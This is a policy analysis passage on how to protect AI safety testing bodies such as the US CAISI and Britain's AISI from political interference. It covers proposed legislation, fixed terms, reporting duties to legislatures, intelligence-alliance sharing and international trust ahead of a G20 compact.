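Size probably protects an agency better than secrecy does. The NSA has thousands of staff who can keep working under an acting director, while a small centre can lose much of its direction when one person leaves. Secrecy may even make interference easier to hide. Reporters found out about Burns's removal within days, but if a White House official quietly asked the NSA to raise the threshold for covered frontier models, outsiders would probably never hear about it because the benchmark is classified.

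Britain's institute, AISI, has had an easier time without being part of an intelligence agency. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept it going since 2023, and it survived the abolition of its parent department. Herbie Bradley, who helped to set it up, credits early political will, freedom to operate, funding and talented staff. The British government gave AISI £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. That money was presumably meant to last several years, and a minister who disliked one report would find it awkward to take the money back. A determined prime minister could still close AISI, which has not yet faced a government that wanted to.

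### A basis in law

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the old AI Safety Institute into CAISI by announcement in June 2025, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, and a successor could presumably close it the same way. Two earlier proposals in Congress would have changed this. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's current duties into law and order a study of moving it out of NIST, Transformer reported. A draft called the Great American AI Act would also let CAISI license private auditors to check developers' models, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

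By December 2026 members of Congress had produced three more ambitious proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a House Republican | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| Who tests the models | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
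| How strict it is | Models must meet government safety standards; CAISI could limit how fast their capabilities grow | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model | No binding federal safety standards |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Their sponsors therefore chose a civilian department, the same one in which CAISI had lost its directors. MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave testing to outside organisations. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, has already asked what role government testing plays if companies can hire their own evaluators, and those two bills make his question more pressing.

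A law can make an institute stronger without making it independent. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss at will, would decide whether to block a model. The secretary's power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, a political appointee could stop a model without most of the testing system meant to inform the decision. Hashim and colleagues also criticise the delay, but because they think AI is advancing too fast to wait.

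The bills will be hard to pass. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump has resisted anything that might hold back the industry, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both houses, and the SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer so far.

### Fixed terms and reports to the legislature

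Giving CAISI's director a fixed term might not prevent a repeat of what happened to Burns. By law, the 24 members of the National Science Board, which sets major policies for a federal agency that funds research, serve six-year terms. AIP, an organisation for physicists that also covers science policy, reported in 2026 that the Trump administration had fired members anyway.

A fixed term protects a director only if the law also forbids dismissal without good reason, and the Supreme Court has limited such protections. In 2020 it struck down the protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but left some room to protect officials with narrow duties and no role in making policy. CAISI's director might fit that exception today, but this would be much harder to argue if Congress gave CAISI power over how fast developers may improve their models. Congress may therefore have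 to choose between a powerful CAISI and a director whom the president cannot easily remove.

A duty to report to Congress avoids this problem, because it doesn't restrict whom the president can fire. Congress could require CAISI to send its committees every evaluation by a fixed date, with a classified annex where necessary. Senator Budd, a Republican, and Representative Khanna, a Democrat, both asked about CAISI's missing reports in the summer of 2026, so there is some interest in both parties. Khanna also asked the Commerce Department to justify the departures of Burns and Fall. From January, Democrats who chair committees will be able to issue subpoenas. Unlike that power, a standing legal duty would not depend on who won the last election.

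### Britain's plans for AISI

AISI has no statute either. It is part of a government department, so a prime minister can move it, as Burnham did in July 2026, or close it without a vote in Parliament.

Most British discussion of a new law is about making developers hand over their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI could get that power only through legislation. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said in August that the government would consider rules requiring testing before release if they proved necessary (IT Pro's *Reports*). The same month, GlobalCapital wrote in *The UK needs better AI governance* that no regulatory framework was in prospect. At the end of November Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to pass a bill on cyber security. The bill would not establish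 AISI in law. It covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers, according to 10 Downing Street.

No minister appears to have proposed a law to protect AISI's independence from ministers. Parliament passed such a law in 2011 for the Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes independent forecasts of the public finances. The chancellor needs the consent of a House of Commons committee to appoint or dismiss the three people who lead it, and they serve fixed terms. A similar law for AISI could also require it to publish a yearly account of its tests. The law would make AISI slower to reorganise, which is a drawback in a field that changes every few months, but Parliament could reduce this problem by protecting the directors and leaving the research agenda to them.

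### What intelligence alliances offer

If a president or prime minister can silence an institute, other governments have less reason to rely on it. Most of them cannot test a frontier model before its release, so they need to rely on someone who can. In an article for CEPA, an American think tank, Marta Granados Hernández argues that these governments do not want to depend on developers' claims or on classified assessments from the US government.

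A few governments are in a better position. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share signals intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. If GCHQ learned that a criminal group was using a particular model to attack hospitals, it could tell its Canadian counterpart which model the group was using and how GCHQ had found out. A public report would have to leave out how GCHQ found out, and perhaps the name of the model. Granados Hernández writes that AISI's partnership with the US government, which Bradley calls "very robust", is built on Britain's place in this alliance.

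In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI, even though Britain belongs to the Five Eyes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI got its access back after 17 days. The alliance may have helped end the dispute quickly, but neither government seems to have explained what changed.

Britain also belongs to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wherever AISI sits. GCHQ can pass AISI's secret findings to its partners and share theirs with AISI staff who have security clearances. Moving the institute into GCHQ might make this faster, but AISI can benefit from the alliance without the move. AISI and CAISI also have their own agreement to share research and testing. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 was public, so readers outside the Five Eyes, such as a bank in Brazil, could read it too.

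### Results that other countries cannot inspect

Most countries with AI safety institutes are outside the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in 2024 with ten members, of which only Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States belong to the alliance. The other six were the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up institutes, according to CEPA. Some governments outside the alliance get American or British intelligence under other arrangements, but none can count on seeing the evidence behind a classified verdict.

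Other countries also have reasons to doubt a verdict from a spy agency. In 2013 newspapers reported, based on Edward Snowden's leaks, that GCHQ had hacked Belgium's main telephone company, whose customers included European Union institutions. If GCHQ told EU officials that a model was safe to use in their offices, they might reasonably wonder whether it had another motive. Publishing the test would not remove the suspicion entirely, but it would let them check the result themselves.

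AISI already gives others some ways to do that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect, AISI's free software for running tests. The network's first joint exercise, in 2024, used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. Checks like these work best on public models. An institute in Kenya can repeat AISI's open tests on a released model, but it has to rely on AISI's account of an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

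Some of AISI's work helps other countries even if they never see it. According to CEPA, before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all. Users in countries such as Kenya and South Korea also got the safer model. A tester inside GCHQ could have found the same vulnerabilities. Foreign governments need to trust an institute mainly when they have to act on its advice, for example by keeping a model out of their hospitals or spending money on new defences.

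Warnings to rivals are the hardest case. Bradley can imagine AISI telling China about a catastrophic danger, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. An intelligence agency could send such a warning, as hostile states sometimes do, but its officials would first have to consider what it might reveal about their sources, and the Chinese government would have to judge whether it was a trick. A civilian institute that had found the danger in its own laboratory could at least explain how it did so.

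### Britain's offer before the G20

Burnham wants Britain to be what he calls an honest broker on AI. He took the idea to the United Nations in September 2026 and proposed a "single set of global principles and standards". Business Standard reported that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". News of the White House's request to the two developers came out the same week.

At the end of November Burnham tried again. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. According to 10 Downing Street, it would have four parts:

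- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also said he was opening AISI's "capabilities and expertise" to other countries. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. He did not say which countries could use AISI, or whether they would get its software, advice from its staff or the results of its confidential tests. Software and advice would cost little to provide and would help governments that are just starting. Confidential results would be more valuable, but the developers who let AISI test their models would probably object to sharing them, and the White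 House might too.

Placement matters most for the third part of the compact. Only four of the G20's 19 member countries belong to the Five Eyes, and the rest include China and Russia, which GCHQ spies on. Neither government is likely to accept GCHQ as an independent expert. AISI has a better chance because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue, it is not the product of either AI superpower. But it depends on American companies for its most important work, and the September dispute showed other countries how quickly the White House can interrupt that work. The Indonesian or Brazilian government might well ask whether AISI would publish a damning report on an American model if it expected to lose access to the next one.

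Bradley doubts that any single outside evaluator could set global standards. Britain could make AISI's tests more convincing to other countries by inviting their specialists to take part, starting with public models and subjects that involve few secrets, such as loss of control. The specialists could then tell their own governments how far to trust the results. GCHQ would struggle to do the same because it hires only British citizens.
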